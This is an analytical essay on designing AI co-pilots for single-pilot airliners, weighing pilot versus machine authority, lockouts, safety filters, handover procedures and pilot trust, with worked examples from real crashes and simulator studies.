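| Pilot has final authority | Aircraft crashes | Aircraft survives |

A delirious pilot who fights the machine presents the same problem as a malicious one, so the argument doesn't depend on malice. Alves and colleagues include incapacitation that looks like malice.

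Even if the argument is right, the two rules need not be equally dangerous. Let *m* be the rate of malicious attempts per flight hour, *s* the share of them that the machine would stop, and *f* the rate at which a faulty machine would crash an aircraft that a pilot override would have saved. If the crashes are equally deadly, removing the override saves lives only when

*sm* > *f*

If *m* is three per billion hours and the machine stops half of the attempts, *f* must be below 1.5 per billion hours. For systems whose failure could destroy an airliner, the usual target is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A machine that barely met that target would prevent slightly more deaths than it caused. The original MCAS missed the target by a very wide margin, and the flaw behind the Qantas 72 upset, which killed no one, appeared about 36 times per billion hours.

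This comparison leaves out confused or unconscious pilots because a machine can rescue most of them without removing their ability to override it. They either don't resist or can be persuaded. The lockout adds protection only against the few pilots who would fight the machine, so its benefit is small and even a low rate of faults can outweigh it.

### The uninterruptible autopilot

Boeing received a patent in 2006 for an "uninterruptible autopilot" that, once activated, would not let anyone on board take back control. The pilots could activate it during a hijacking, as could sensors on the aircraft or a government agency by radio or satellite. It would then fly the aircraft to a chosen airport and land.

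An autopilot that the crew cannot switch off would make sense for pilots under duress, because a hijacker gains nothing by threatening a pilot who can no longer change the aircraft's course. But a malicious pilot would not activate the system against himself, so sensors or people on the ground would have to do it. If they were mistaken, or the system was faulty, a capable and well-meaning crew could not take back control. Activating it would therefore require far stronger evidence than activating Emergency Autoland, which a pilot can cancel.

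The system remains a proposal. Concerns about its safety, including the possibility of hacking, have kept it out of service. Some conspiracy theorists blame it for the loss of flight 370, but no one has published evidence that any airliner carries it.

### Dividing authority in advance

Designers could give the machine final authority in a few defined situations and the pilot final authority in all others. Alves and colleagues say there can be only one ultimate authority "for any situation", which seems to leave room for such a split. But one of those colleagues, Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell, says in *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance* that the same party must have final authority in every situation, because otherwise someone needs the authority to decide which situation it is.

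He is right that a divided rule gives this decision to the sensors and software that classify the situation. But their authority can be very narrow. Suppose an autopilot rejected any altitude setting below the terrain ahead unless the aircraft was approaching a runway. It would have rejected the 100-foot setting on the Germanwings flight without any evidence about the co-pilot's state of mind. If a faulty map made it reject a proper setting, a sound pilot could switch the autopilot off and fly by hand, so the mistake would do little harm.

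A malicious pilot could also switch this protection off, so it is easy to defeat. To make it stronger, the machine would have to overrule manual flying as well. Even that would not be enough because many other systems within a pilot's reach are critical to safety, as Driscoll points out. The machine would need to control the pilot's access to nearly all of them, including the circuit breakers, which cut the power to individual pieces of equipment.

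Crews use switches to isolate faulty equipment, and the cutout switches were the only way to shut MCAS off permanently. If designers remove a switch to stop a malicious pilot, a sound pilot can't use it against a faulty machine. But designers can make this choice one switch at a time, so a design can handle part of each danger. Alves and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that it must handle one or the other.

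A rule that prevents an aircraft from descending to the ground can't apply throughout a flight, because it must lapse near a runway to allow landing. In 1982 the captain of a Japan Airlines DC-8, who had schizophrenia, pushed the nose down at 164 feet on final approach. The aircraft crashed into the sea 510 metres short of the runway, killing 24 people. A system that enforced a terrain rule but allowed normal landings would have had almost no time to distinguish this descent from a normal one.

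### Independent evidence of danger

The two imaginary flights look alike only because all the evidence comes from the AI co-pilot. A safe-flight monitor with its own sensors and map would detect a mountain ahead if the pilot were malicious, and no mountain if the machine were faulty. A simple voting circuit could then follow the majority of the pilot, the AI co-pilot and the monitor, without anyone having to judge the pilot's intentions.

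This appears to be the exception that Alves and colleagues say cannot exist, since it protects the aircraft from both a malicious pilot and a faulty AI co-pilot. They could reply, correctly, that the voting circuit now has final authority and the pilot can't override it if it fails, so the circuit presents the same conflict that the AI co-pilot did. The design is still worthwhile because engineers can test a voting circuit far more thoroughly than software that plans and flies.

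The monitor must not act alone, though. Alves and colleagues express its effect on safety as a limit on risk per unit of time:

risk ≤ *c*₁ × *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>M1</sub> + *c*₂ × *P*<sub>M2</sub>

Here *F*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and AI co-pilot, fails dangerously. *P*<sub>M1</sub> is the probability that the monitor misses the failure, and *P*<sub>M2</sub> is the probability that it raises a false alarm. The costs of these two errors are *c*₁ and *c*₂. As a rough target, they suggest that the monitor should miss no more than one failure in ten and raise about one false alarm per aircraft per year, or one in about 10,000 hours.

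That may be tolerable for an alarm the pilot can override, but if the same monitor locked the pilot out, *c*₂ would rise enormously. At three malicious attempts per billion hours, there would be about 33,000 false lockouts for every real attempt.

Voting reduces this number, but as with duplicate sensors, only to the extent that the machines fail independently. Suppose the AI co-pilot makes a dangerous error once in a million hours, and the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at the same moment. They would outvote a sound pilot once in 10 billion hours, much less often than pilots turn malicious. But if 1% of the AI co-pilot's errors came from a cause that also misled the monitor, such as a shared map, the two would outvote the pilot ten times per billion hours, more than three times the assumed rate of malice.

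Two machines can also make the same mistake when both are working as designed. If US Airways flight 1549 had carried an AI co-pilot and a monitor that both recognised only runways as places to land, they could have outvoted the captain when he headed for the Hudson River. A pilot may know something that neither machine's model includes, but still has only one vote of three.

The necessary hardware would be expensive as well. Driscoll notes that a component can fail and show different symptoms to different observers, so that they disagree about what is wrong. To tolerate one such failure, a computer system needs at least four units that fail separately, with three independent communication paths. He considers a machine with this much authority too invasive to install in existing aircraft.

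### A second person on board

Another human in the cockpit can tell an emergency landing on a river from a deliberate crash. He can also talk to the pilot, and his presence alone may discourage a suicidal one. Days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's regulator recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant standing in for an absent pilot could at least open the door to let him back in.

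In March 2012 a second person prevented a possible disaster. The captain of a JetBlue A320 became incoherent after leaving New York and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer kept him out, let in an off-duty captain and diverted to Texas, while passengers restrained the incoherent captain. The locked door helped this crew because the disturbed pilot was outside the cockpit, whereas on another flight it shut the captain out and the disturbed pilot in.

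A second person can't always stop the pilot, however. On the Japan Airlines flight, the co-pilot tried to pull the nose up while the captain pushed forward with both hands. The BEA also lists a 1994 Royal Air Maroc flight on which the captain deliberately flew into the ground and the co-pilot, also in the cockpit, couldn't stop him. The BEA concluded that a two-person rule makes such an act harder but can't prevent it, and that the rule may create a new risk by letting another person into the cockpit.

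An AI co-pilot might make the second person more effective. A designer could allow it to lock out one pilot's controls only if another authorised person on board consented. A faulty machine could not then lock out a pilot by itself, and a malicious pilot could not stop a sound machine that the other person backed.

The arrangement fails if the second person is also malicious, or if a hijacker coerces them. It also needs someone who can judge a technical dispute within seconds, which an attendant may not be able to do. And it keeps a second person on the flight deck, which defeats the main purpose of flying with one pilot.

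### An arbiter on the ground

Most proposals for single-pilot airliners put the second person on the ground. Schmid and Stanton worked out on paper how this arrangement might handle a malicious pilot. In their design, a remote co-pilot helps with departures and arrivals, serving four to six aircraft in turn, and is on call during the cruise. Onboard software monitors the pilot's health and his entries into the aircraft's systems. A suspicious entry triggers a connection to the remote co-pilot, who joins as an assistant. If the software classifies the pilot as no longer in control, it disables his inputs and passes control to the ground, where the remote co-pilot can land the aircraft using automatic landing equipment.

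They transferred six real flights to this imagined airliner and used STPA, a hazard analysis method, to look for unsafe actions. Four of the flights involved medical incapacitation. The other two were the Japan Airlines and Germanwings crashes. According to the analysis, the system could have prevented both.

The Germanwings case shows how the response would depend on the strength of the evidence. On the outbound flight, the brief selection of a 100-foot target altitude would have connected the remote co-pilot, but the pilot could have told him that all was well. The event might have gone into a database or led to an appointment with a pilot support programme, but Schmid and Stanton think it unlikely that anyone would have taken the pilot off duty. On the second flight, a 100-foot target, idle engines and high speed in mid-cruise would together have triggered the lockout.

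The study is useful for laying out who would have to do what, but it tests only half of the dilemma. The pilot was unfit on all six flights, so none could show what would happen if the software locked out a fit pilot by mistake. Schmid and Stanton also assumed a reliable and secure data link, did not consider hacking and ran no simulator trials. The one airline pilot who checked their results said that even a human would find the 100-foot setting hard to judge. In an earlier European project, other pilots who tried a prototype of the threat-assessment software doubted its interpretations.

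The remote co-pilot also doesn't settle who has final authority. The pilot on board has it, but the software can take it from him if it determines that he has lost control. If the data link fails while he is unfit to fly, an automatic landing system on the aircraft would have to land it without help from the ground.

A ground operator who can take over an aircraft alone could also be malicious. Driscoll argues that the danger could be greater than in the cockpit, since a ground operator doesn't face certain death and could crash more than one aircraft. He proposes requiring two independent ground crews to agree, each with its own communication channel. But if each crew has a 1% chance of being unreachable, requiring both makes a rescue impossible about 2% of the time. Letting either crew act alone cuts this to 0.01%, but then one malicious crew could seize the aircraft. Driscoll doubts that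 an airline would save much money by replacing one cockpit crew with two on the ground, even if several aircraft shared them.

### A new route for attack

Outsiders might also gain control through the link. People already impersonate air traffic controllers by radio. Driscoll reports 18 such cases in Britain in 1999 and several a year in the United States, and thinks many go unreported. A pilot can question a false radio instruction, but could not refuse a false command sent to the controls over a link with final authority.

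Encryption would make this much harder, but an airliner crosses many jurisdictions. Some countries restrict the import of encryption, and governments may demand access to the keys. Driscoll asks which governments an airline could trust with the keys. Encryption also adds delay, which matters if someone on the ground is flying the aircraft by hand, and it doesn't protect against an authorised operator who misuses his access.

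Coordinated attacks also weaken the case for voting. Independent machines rarely suffer the same random fault at the same moment, but an attacker can target them together. The calculated rate of one wrong vote in 10 billion hours therefore doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

Pilots raised the security objection in 2018, when the US Congress considered funding research into single-pilot cargo aircraft with remote assistance. According to Schmid and Stanton, they feared that premature technology would reduce safety and expose aircraft systems to cyberattack, and they urged Congress to reject the measure. The final law left the programme out. Pilots also had jobs to protect, but the objection is sound wherever someone on the ground can override the pilots. It is much weaker against a link that only sends information to the ground. For example, showing controllers the Germanwings aircraft's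 selected altitude would not have given anyone a new way to access its controls. It might have alerted controllers up to three minutes earlier, although they still could not have stopped the descent.

### Keeping an unfit pilot off the flight

Every in-flight defence has drawbacks like these, so today's system relies mainly on prevention. Schmid, Vollrath and Stanton found that two-pilot airlines manage the risk of homicide-suicide through medical rules and pilot support programmes. They also found that cockpit door design still involves trade-offs, as does weighing privacy against public safety.

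Before the Germanwings crash, several doctors had seen signs of the co-pilot's illness. One diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks beforehand and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the airline nor the aviation authorities knew. Under German law, doctors could be imprisoned for breaching confidentiality, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance did not cover the income he would lose if he could no longer fly. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and that this fear may have kept him from reporting his condition.

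Its recommendations therefore included clearer rules on when doctors may report a pilot, financial protection for pilots who lose their licences, and ways for some to keep flying under supervision while taking antidepressants. None of these requires deciding whether a pilot or a machine should have final control. But software that recorded every odd altitude setting could undermine these measures. Schmid and Stanton note that pilots already worry that such data could cost them their licences, and a pilot who fears that has another reason to hide an illness.

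## How can a machine step in by degrees and hand control back?

An AI co-pilot can't talk a malicious pilot out of crashing, but most pilots who are making a mistake would be glad to be told. At Jacksonville, the first officer pointed out the mode change and then told the captain to climb. An AI co-pilot could start the same way. If that didn't work, it could limit how fast the captain descended before taking the controls from him.

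The aircraft loses height during each attempt to persuade the pilot. In the example based on that flight, it is 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the AI co-pilot spends ten seconds on a question, ten on its reasons and five on a warning, the aircraft loses 625 feet. Levelling off with an extra quarter of a g takes only about 40 feet more, so the AI can still take over in time, at least over flat ground. If the aircraft were descending at 6,000 feet a minute, it would hit the ground as the pilot was answering the question.

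Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the human's role to the time available. A human can approve every action when decisions are far apart, as in planning a route. When people may be too slow to approve each action, the machine acts and a human supervises. An AI co-pilot might have to switch from one arrangement to the other during a single descent.

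### From a hint to a takeover

The times below are rough estimates for an alert pilot, not measurements.

| Step | Example at Jacksonville | Time the pilot needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Highlight the altitude on his display | Half a minute or more | He doesn't notice |
| Question | "Did you intend to descend here?" | About 10 seconds | It distracts him, or he says yes out of habit |
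| Give reasons | "The chart requires 2,600 feet here" | 10 to 20 seconds | He rejects a correct explanation or accepts a wrong one |
| Warn | "Climb now" | About 5 seconds | A false alarm causes a needless climb, or he ignores the next alarm |
| Limit a command | Allow only a slow descent | None | It blocks a descent he needs |
| Blend commands | Fly partway between his command and the machine's | None | The mixture is worse than either command |
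| Take control | Level off and climb | None | A false takeover |

The last three steps don't need the pilot's time, but they do need enough height for the manoeuvre.

Alves and colleagues illustrate the milder steps with speed brakes, panels that increase drag. An AI co-pilot might ask permission to deploy them, or wait for an order. If the pilot orders them at the wrong moment, one sample requirement has the machine refuse. Another has it report that the airspeed is too high and ask whether the pilot is sure. These designs are very different because only the second leaves final authority with the pilot. Alves and colleagues say that whether the pilot can insist depends on how much authority the designers have given the machine.

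The wording of a question also matters. Alves and colleagues note that in cockpit recordings from several crashes, junior crew members raised critical information so indirectly that the captain understood too late. An AI co-pilot has no career to protect, so its designers can make it speak bluntly.

Blending is the strangest of the steps. In its simplest form, the aircraft follows a weighted average of the two commands:

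*u* = (1 − *w*)*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + *wu*<sub>machine</sub>

The weight *w* on the machine's command runs from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose the pilot banks 20° left to avoid a mast straight ahead and the machine commands 20° right. Either turn would avoid a collision, but with *w* at one half the commands cancel, the wings stay level and the aircraft hits the mast. Blending the two commands is safer when pilot and machine have the same plan and differ only in how hard to turn.

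### Air India 855: when an explanation may not help

On the evening of 1 January 1978, Air India flight 855, a Boeing 747, took off from Bombay over a dark sea. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-237B VT-EBD, Sunday 1 January 1978*, it began a gentle right turn about a minute later. When the wings were level again, the captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is banked, still showed a right bank. He said something had happened to his instrument. The co-pilot misunderstood and replied, "Mine has also toppled", adding that it looked fine. The flight engineer noticed the captain's indicator disagreed with a third, spare one.

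The aircraft rolled left past 90° and dived into the sea less than two minutes after take-off, killing all 213 people aboard. Investigators concluded that the captain probably became disoriented after his indicator failed.

Alves and colleagues use this crash to criticise research on explainable AI, which tries to make software give reasons that people can follow. They say such research usually treats the listener as a "blank slate" who only needs to be informed. But the captain already had a view of the situation. His own instrument showed a right bank, he had no visible horizon to check it against, and the co-pilot's reply could easily have sounded like confirmation. If an AI co-pilot had told him the aircraft was banking left, he might have concluded that it had failed too.

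A message about the indicator the pilot was relying on, such as "Your indicator has failed. Use the standby," would have been more likely to work. He could have checked that with a glance. The machine could also have blanked the failed display to remove the false reading. But if the software had misidentified the faulty indicator, it would have blanked a good one.

Even a well-chosen message might have come too late, because less than a minute passed between the turn and the crash. Alves and colleagues point out that a pilot in an emergency may not have time to absorb an interpretation of events very different from his own. They therefore want the system to show its interpretation throughout the flight, so that pilot and system can detect any difference early. They also suggest that the system should infer from the pilot's behaviour what he has missed. They cite Asiana flight 214, which crashed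 in San Francisco in 2013, as a case where pilots did not realise that the automation had stopped giving them support they expected. In such a case, telling the pilots the one fact they had missed would be far more useful than giving them a full account of the system's reasoning.

### Changing the command as little as possible

If the pilot isn't persuaded, the machine can still limit the harm without taking over completely. A safety filter between the source of a command and the controls passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Hobbs and Li describe a broader family of such designs, called run time assurance. The commands can come from a pilot or from a neural network too complex to verify, but the filter is simple enough for engineers to inspect fully. The F-16's automatic ground collision system belongs to this family, though it replaces the pilot's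 command instead of adjusting it.

A simplified filter for altitude shows the idea. Let *h* be the aircraft's height in metres above a floor that designers have set, and let *u* be its vertical speed, which is negative in a descent. The filter requires

*u* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the floor. The permitted command closest to the pilot's is then

*u* = max(*u*<sub>pilot</sub>, −*αh*)

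With *α* = 0.1 per second, a pilot who commands a descent of 10 metres per second, about 2,000 feet a minute, gets all of it above 100 metres. At 50 metres the filter trims the descent to 5 metres per second, and at 20 metres to 2. If he keeps asking for 10, his height after *t* seconds of filtering is

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*αt*</sup>

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the height at which filtering began. Starting at 100 metres, he reaches 50 after about 7 seconds and 10 after about 23, but never quite reaches the floor. He can climb whenever he likes. With *α* = 0.5, the filter would leave the same descent alone down to 20 metres, but would then have to slow it five times as sharply.

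This calculation assumes that the aircraft can change its vertical speed instantly. In reality the nose has to rise before the wings produce more lift, and only then does the flight path bend upwards. Suppose a pilot is diving at 50 metres per second. With *α* = 0.1, the filter permits this down to 500 metres. If the aircraft can reduce its rate of descent by only 2 metres per second each second, it needs 625 metres to level off, so it goes 125 metres through the floor. A two-second delay adds another 100 metres. A more realistic condition is

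*h* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ*

where *v* is the current rate of descent, *a* is how quickly the aircraft can reduce it, and *τ* is the delay. The filter must also check the airspeed, because pulling up too hard at low speed could stall the aircraft.

Allowing for sensor error makes the filter more restrictive. If the height reading may be 30 metres too high, the filter has to subtract 30 metres before it applies the rule. At an indicated 50 metres, it would then permit a descent of only 2 metres per second instead of 5. A 30-metre margin would still be far too small for an altimeter error like the Q400 crew's, which was roughly 800 feet, or 240 metres.

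The smallest change to a command isn't always the safest. A pilot might be descending to pass beneath another aircraft, and a filter that enforced only a minimum altitude could keep him in that aircraft's path. Designers can add a condition for traffic, but sometimes no command will satisfy both conditions. The filter then needs a rule for which one to break, and someone has to weigh the risks and choose that rule before the flight.

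### Air-Guardian: comparing where pilot and machine look

A safety filter responds only when a command is unsafe. Researchers at MIT tried to detect trouble earlier by checking whether the pilot was looking at the wrong thing. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, Air-Guardian, which uses a neural network trained to imitate expert pilots.

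For each image the network receives, an algorithm calculates how strongly each pixel influenced the network's command. The researchers call the result an attention map. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The software then finds the map's weighted centre:

*d* = Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the position of a pixel and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its influence. The guardian intervenes if this centre is more than a set distance from the pilot's gaze. (The paper's equation prints the inequality the other way round, but its text describes this rule.) In the general design, an optimiser can mix the two commands during an intervention, but in the simulator test the guardian had full control until the intervention ended.

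For that test, six people untrained in the task flew a simulated fixed-wing aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. The collision rate was 46% when they flew alone and 23% with the guardian. Their average score, which rewarded reaching waypoints and staying in the air, rose from 0.31 to 0.49. The researchers used untrained people because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot.

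Halving the collision rate is a large effect, but the guardian may have achieved it simply by flying better than novices. Yin and colleagues report no flights in which the guardian flew alone, or took over at random moments for the same share of the time. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much the attention maps contributed. The p-value is 0.0004, but a study of only six participants is weak evidence about pilots in general.

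The flight test used a small quadrotor drone. Six people each flew it towards a red camping chair 16 times, with the guardian helping on half of those flights. With the guardian, the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10, and the average maximum distance from a straight path fell from 1.03 to 0.86. The paper gives no units, and the difference in distance was only borderline significant. Flying more slowly makes a collision less likely for a drone that can hover, but it could stall an aeroplane. The researchers used both a second network that imitated a pilot and an eye tracker to represent the pilot's attention, and the paper does not make clear which produced these figures.

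A pilot whose attention differs from the machine's may be doing his job well, for example by checking an engine gauge or searching for an aircraft that a controller has mentioned. The guardian's attention map tended to highlight the next waypoint, so a pilot who looked at an obstacle instead could trigger a false takeover. The researchers set the threshold by hand, and Yin told MIT News that the system can be adjusted to the situation. A looser threshold would reduce false takeovers but increase missed ones.

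Matching attention doesn't show that the pilot is right, either. The captain of Air India 855 was presumably watching his attitude indicator, which is where a pilot flying at night should look. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee safety when the pilot and guardian look at the same place, because the guardian then doesn't check the pilot's command. Their mathematical proof of safety treats attention as the rate at which a command changes with the image. By that measure, two pilots' attention would match if they reacted to every change in the same way, even if one always steered ten degrees further left. The researchers suggest adding safety constraints, which would serve much the same purpose as the filter described above.

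When the pilot and the AI are attending to different things, the AI has better reason to inform the pilot than to take over. A needless cue probably does little harm, but a needless takeover near the ground could be fatal. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tested such cues in a simulated drone-control task, using an eye tracker to trigger visual cues that guided the operators' attention. Participants did better than in a control session, although 88% of them did not notice the cues.

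### Handing control back

After a takeover, pilot and machine need an unambiguous way to exchange control. In a human crew, one pilot hands over the controls aloud and the other confirms taking them. Alves and colleagues want the AI co-pilot to display its current role continuously. They also suggest requiring several deliberate actions before a pilot can override a machine that is the designated pilot flying. One reason is that pilots have accidentally disconnected the autopilot by bumping the control column, which Alves and colleagues say led to the loss of at least two airliners. But each extra action also delays a pilot trying to stop a faulty machine.

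The aircraft should not lurch when control changes hands. Suppose ice is making the aircraft nose-heavy and the machine is holding the nose up. If a pilot takes over with his stick centred, the nose will drop unless the software carries over the machine's last command and fades it out as he responds. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) describes a proposal for such a "bumpless" transfer, using a display that shows the pilot more of what the automation is doing. Pilots often don't know what it is doing, which makes a sudden handover harder.

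A returning pilot may also have missed something outside the aircraft. For example, he may come back to the flight deck and demand control because he didn't hear a controller order a climb. Alves and colleagues say the AI co-pilot should keep control until it has briefed him and the two have agreed on what to do next.

The briefing could consist of the new altitude, the aircraft's present height and a recording of the controller's instruction. Alves and colleagues already want the system to record and replay long instructions. A replay would let the pilot check the machine's account, since its speech software may have acted on an instruction meant for another aircraft. If the machine could withhold control until the pilot agreed, it could keep a fit pilot from correcting its mistake. It would be better to let a fit pilot take over once he has heard the briefing, even if he still disagrees.

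If the machine itself is failing, there may be no time for any of this. It should then hand over at once and tell the pilot the most urgent fact, such as that the airspeed is unreliable. If the machine is working and the aircraft is seconds from touchdown, letting the machine finish the landing would usually be safer.

Handing back control is harder when the machine took over because the pilot was unfit. If the pilot has had a seizure, Alves and colleagues would have the AI co-pilot keep alerting him that it has control until he acknowledges this. It would then watch for his inputs or requests, and confirm that he is competent before returning control. They don't say how it would confirm this. A hypoxic pilot can still answer a simple prompt, so it would be better to ask him for the aircraft's altitude, its latest clearance and his plan for landing.

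The machine could then return control in stages. The pilot might first give spoken instructions, then fly with a safety filter, and finally fly without it. If he commanded a dangerous descent during the filtered stage, the filter would limit the harm, and the command would be good evidence that he wasn't ready. These tests assess only his ability to fly, not his intentions.

### Putting disagreement on record

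Some disagreements will remain after the machine has given its reasons. The pilot could record these disagreements, as Alves and colleagues propose, so that engineers can improve both the AI co-pilot and the safe-flight monitor.

Registering a disagreement could also help during the flight. A simple override makes the machine follow the pilot's order, but its data may still point to a different action. Alves and colleagues warn that this would leave the system in an uncertain state. If the pilot could add a reason, such as "runway in sight", the software might revise its assessment or at least stop repeating the same question.

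Some causes will be mundane. An airline may have loaded a revised procedure into the machine without briefing the pilot, or the pilot may have newer instructions than the machine. A log of which version each was using would make such cases easy to identify.

Establishing whether the pilot or the machine was right will often be much harder. If the pilot overrides the machine and lands safely, the machine's plan might have been safe too. If he gives in to a machine that is wrong, he may never register a disagreement. Engineers would therefore need to replay flights in a simulator, including some on which nobody objected, and test what the rejected command would have done.

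Alves and colleagues also suggest that a future AI co-pilot could learn from discrepancies and adapt automatically. Letting it adapt in service seems unwise, because it could learn pilots' bad habits along with their corrections. They also say that revalidating a whole system after every small piece of learning isn't feasible with current methods. It would be safer for engineers to collect the discrepancies, change the software in batches and test each new version before anyone flies with it.

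## Do pilots trust machines that intervene, and by the right amount?

A log of disagreements would show how often pilots reject an AI co-pilot's proposals. But a pilot who never rejects one may have an excellent machine or may have stopped checking it. Researchers have to compare the pilot's trust with what the machine can do to tell which is true.

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research from several fields, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach his goals when the outcome is uncertain and he has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the machine on or following its advice. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. A pilot may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but use it anyway because he is overworked. The King Air crew relied on Autoland all the way to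 the runway, but according to the operator they watched it throughout and were ready to take over.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Too much trust leads people to misuse a machine. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject a good machine, as did the paper mill operators they describe, who refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also vary with the task. A pilot might be right to trust an AI co-pilot to hold an altitude but not to understand a garbled radio call.

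Suppose an AI co-pilot intervenes 100 times and is right 90 times. Two pilots both rate their trust in it at nine out of ten, and both leave it on for every flight:

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interventions accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong interventions accepted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Mistakes | 0 | 20 |

Only the number of mistakes distinguishes these pilots. A questionnaire or a record of how often they relied on the machine would not. The number of mistakes is also the hardest of the three to obtain, because someone has to establish which interventions were right.

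### How F-16 pilots came to accept Auto GCAS

The best evidence from working pilots concerns Auto GCAS, conventional automation that pulls an F-16 away from the ground. Pilots initially met it with "fierce resistance", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Their opinion matters because they can switch the system off.

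Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The system's ability to avoid false alarms did the most to build their trust. The developers had worked out how to avoid false alarms by having pilots fly towards terrain and pull up by hand when they no longer felt comfortable. Those pilots also rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

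These flights gave the developers what they call a nuisance budget, the time between the point when a pilot would no longer find an automatic pull-up annoying and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 1.5 seconds. An F-16 in a 30° dive at 250 metres per second loses about 410 feet of height a second and needs 690 feet to pull out at 5 g, so the system would have to start the pull-up between about 1,300 and 690 feet above the ground. In a 10° dive at the same speed, the range would be about 290 to 80 feet. No single height suits both dives, although earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground.

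The test pilots had other reasons to trust the system. They had seen it work in tests, and it rolled the wings level and pulled up much as they had been trained to. Two chevrons on the head-up display also moved towards each other as an automatic pull-up approached, so it did not surprise the pilots.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots, who usually see far less of a new system than test pilots do, and reported the first year's results in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots trusted it more when it saved lives, and those who blamed a fault on the hardware could still trust the system's design. Pilots also kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. They said their reputations did not suffer when the system activated to stop them from hitting the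 ground.

These interviews are good evidence of what pilots cared about, but weaker evidence that they trusted the system the right amount. To test that, researchers would have to ask pilots what they expected the system to do in particular dives and compare their answers with what it did. The Air Force also helped develop the system, and its researchers took part in both studies.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019) reports a larger survey, of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Those who found the system more useful also tended to use it more. Both measures came from the same survey, so a pilot who liked the system may have answered both sets of questions generously. Using the system also doesn't require much trust. If it almost never interferes, even a pilot who thinks it has only a 50% chance of saving him should leave it on.

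Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively because they believe it will always save them, and might use the display's chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. Ho and colleagues later found that the display could change how pilots fly. A feature that helps pilots understand the machine may therefore also lead them to fly differently, contrary to the designers' assumption.

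### An automated pilot with a human analyst

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, a simulator study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, shows more directly what people do when a protective system fails. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average age of 23. Each played an analyst rather than a pilot, sitting in the cabin of a surveillance aircraft and identifying armed ships among fishing boats and cargo ships while an automated pilot flew.

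One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to redirect it around the areas that enemy weapons could reach. The other avoided these areas by itself, using a route planner and a safety filter. At each moment the filter chose the permitted command *u* closest to the planned command *û*:

minimise ‖*u* − *û*‖², subject to *ḣ*<sub>i</sub> ≥ −*α*<sub>i</sub>(*h*<sub>i</sub>) for every enemy ship *i*

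Here *h*<sub>i</sub> measures how far the aircraft is outside the range of ship *i*, *ḣ*<sub>i</sub> is how quickly that margin is changing, and *α*<sub>i</sub> limits how fast it may shrink. A filter that slows a descent towards a minimum height works the same way, but this one has a separate condition for each ship.

| | Fixed pattern | Automatic avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Damage with few ships | Negligible | Negligible |
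| Damage with many ships | Higher | Very low, except when avoidance failed |
| Mission time | Shorter | Longer |
| Spread of the middle half of scores, many ships | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed the awareness question, many ships | 70.3% | 44.4% |

The scores combine damage and mission time on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatic avoidance made results much more consistent when there were many ships, although missions took longer.

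The fall in situation awareness, or participants' grasp of what was happening around them, is less certain than it looks. In the examples Agbeyibor and colleagues give, participants answered a different question after each kind of flight. After flights with many ships, they had to say how many red targets had appeared if the pattern was fixed, but which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships if avoidance was automatic. The second question may simply have been harder. The gap of 26 percentage points also amounts to only about seven people.

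The avoidance failures are more troubling. When there were many ships, the filter sometimes could not find a command that satisfied every condition, and the aircraft flew on into weapons range unless the analyst redirected it. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute the resulting damage to over-reliance. That is partly right, but the analysts also had ships to classify, and the designers had given them no alarm for these failures. A message that avoidance had failed might have prevented much of the damage without changing anyone's trust.

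Participants who experienced a failure said afterwards that they trusted the automated pilot less. The researchers describe this as calibration, but they gave the trust questionnaire only once, after the last flight, so they couldn't measure the change or compare trust in the two versions. Lower trust isn't necessarily better calibrated, either. The interviews are more encouraging, because most participants would have trusted the system with general navigation but not with precise flying near enemy ships, a distinction that matches where it failed.

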